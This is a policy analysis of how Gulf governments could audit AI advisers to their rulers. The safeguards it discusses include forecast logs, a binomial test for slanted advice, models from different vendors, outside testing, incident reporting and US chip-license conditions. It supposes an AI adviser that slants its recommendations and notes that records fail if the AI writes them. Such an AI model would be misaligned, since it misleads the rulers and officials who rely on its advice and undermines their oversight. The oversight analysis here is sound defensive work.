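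Israel has tried a more formal human channel. After Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973, its military intelligence service set up a small "devil's advocate" unit to argue against the accepted view. Israeli media reported that the head of the unit gave warnings before Hamas attacked in October 2023 and that commanders did not act on them. Such a channel fails if the ruler stops listening or if the people in it are afraid to speak. Fear is the larger problem in Riyadh. In Abu Dhabi, one of the ruler's brothers could do the job, but only if he did not also own the AI company.

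An AI adviser's forecasts are easy to check if someone has kept them. For each important decision, an official could record the AI's recommendation, its forecast and the ruler's choice. After a year or two, someone else could add what happened.

This could reveal a slant after as few as ten separate forecasts about the benefits of data centers. If the AI were unbiased, each forecast would be about as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that at least nine of the ten would be too high is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent. An auditor who found such a record would have good reason to look more closely, even without understanding how the model worked.

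The ruler or the secretariat that prepares cabinet meetings could order such records. The UAE already has some of what they would require. Its Cabinet AI Adviser links new topics to past decisions. Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* quotes the country's AI minister as saying that every government entity has a chief AI officer to ensure accountability. In October the minister described an "agents control tower" for following AI systems' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the tower also records how decisions turn out. No comparable record is known in the Saudi Royal Court.

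Records are not a reliable safeguard if the AI system writes them or if officials can edit them later. Officials also have a strong motive to destroy them when they are embarrassing, as when a minister has followed bad advice on a favorite royal project.

If the finance and energy ministries used models from different developers, an error in one model would be less likely to mislead both ministries. A ruler or prime minister could require this when buying AI, though the state would have to pay for a second contract.

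Current policy mostly favors shared systems. A single National AI System serves all the federal boards, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) explains that FedAI spares ministries from each building a separate system. But FedAI has 17 partners, so ministries could share its servers and security while using different models. Saudi Arabia's Responsible AI Policy aims to reduce "fragmentation" in how government bodies adopt and oversee AI, according to the OECD. Common safety rules are sensible, but it would be a mistake for all government bodies to get advice from the same model.

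Different models may still make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second model is still a useful check, but a weaker one than a second source of information.

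### Testers, vendors and Washington

Before any minister used an AI adviser, outside testers could give it invented policy proposals and check whether its advice was slanted. Either government could require this, and so could the developer of the underlying model.

Saudi Arabia has come closer to doing so. In April 2026 SDAIA was consulting on a draft policy that would bar the release of high-risk AI systems until SDAIA had accredited their safety tests, and would let it suspend dangerous ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). In July it adopted a risk management framework that covers government bodies. One of the framework's examples is a government body that uses AI for internal reporting, according to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia national AI risk management framework launched*. That use is quite close to an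 adviser's work. But the framework is not binding, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) notes.

The greater weakness is that the bodies responsible for testing AI are not independent of the rulers. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs SDAIA, and the national cybersecurity authority reports directly to the Royal Court, according to Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves*. In the UAE, the Cabinet can license AI projects that no existing rules cover, according to Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government*, so it could end up approving an AI system that advises it.

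A foreign institute would be more independent, but neither ruler would let it read cabinet papers. The official description of the Cabinet AI Adviser emphasizes confidentiality (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). Testing with invented proposals would avoid that problem, but it would not show what happens when an aide adds new instructions the week after the test.

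**Incident reports from vendors.** Governments could write contracts that require their AI suppliers to report serious faults within a few days. Saudi data law already has a narrower rule, which requires organizations to report serious leaks of personal data to SDAIA within 72 hours. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but that does not ensure that a customer in Abu Dhabi hears about them.

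In the UAE, a vendor's incident report should go to Tahnoon, the national security adviser, and at the same time to at least one other senior royal and the developer of the model. Inception42 planned to begin installing AI agents across the federal government, with limited human intervention, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. The company belongs to Tahnoon's G42, so a report that went only to him would reach a man whose own company was at fault. Even with several recipients, vendors would mostly report crashes, leaks and break-ins, because a slightly slanted recommendation would not look like an incident to an engineer.

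The United States is the only outsider that could impose rules on either ruler. Its current license conditions on chips mainly cover who uses them and whether they could reach China. It could add conditions on AI systems that advise the government, such as outside testing and a log that nobody can edit. These would have a precedent, because since 2025 the US government has told its own agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterward.

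Humain still needs licenses, so the Commerce Department could attach such terms to the company's next shipment. The department has less influence over the UAE because it exempted Emirati ministries in July. Its best opportunity there is April 6, 2027, when the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires.

Such conditions could easily fail. American officials might use access to the logs to spy on an ally, or drop the conditions in exchange for an investment. The Trump family's business with Tahnoon would make any lenient decision hard to trust. A ruler who resented the terms could also run an open model on chips he already had. A narrower condition, such as requiring G42 to show each year that someone outside the company had tested the systems it sells to ministries, would have a better chance.
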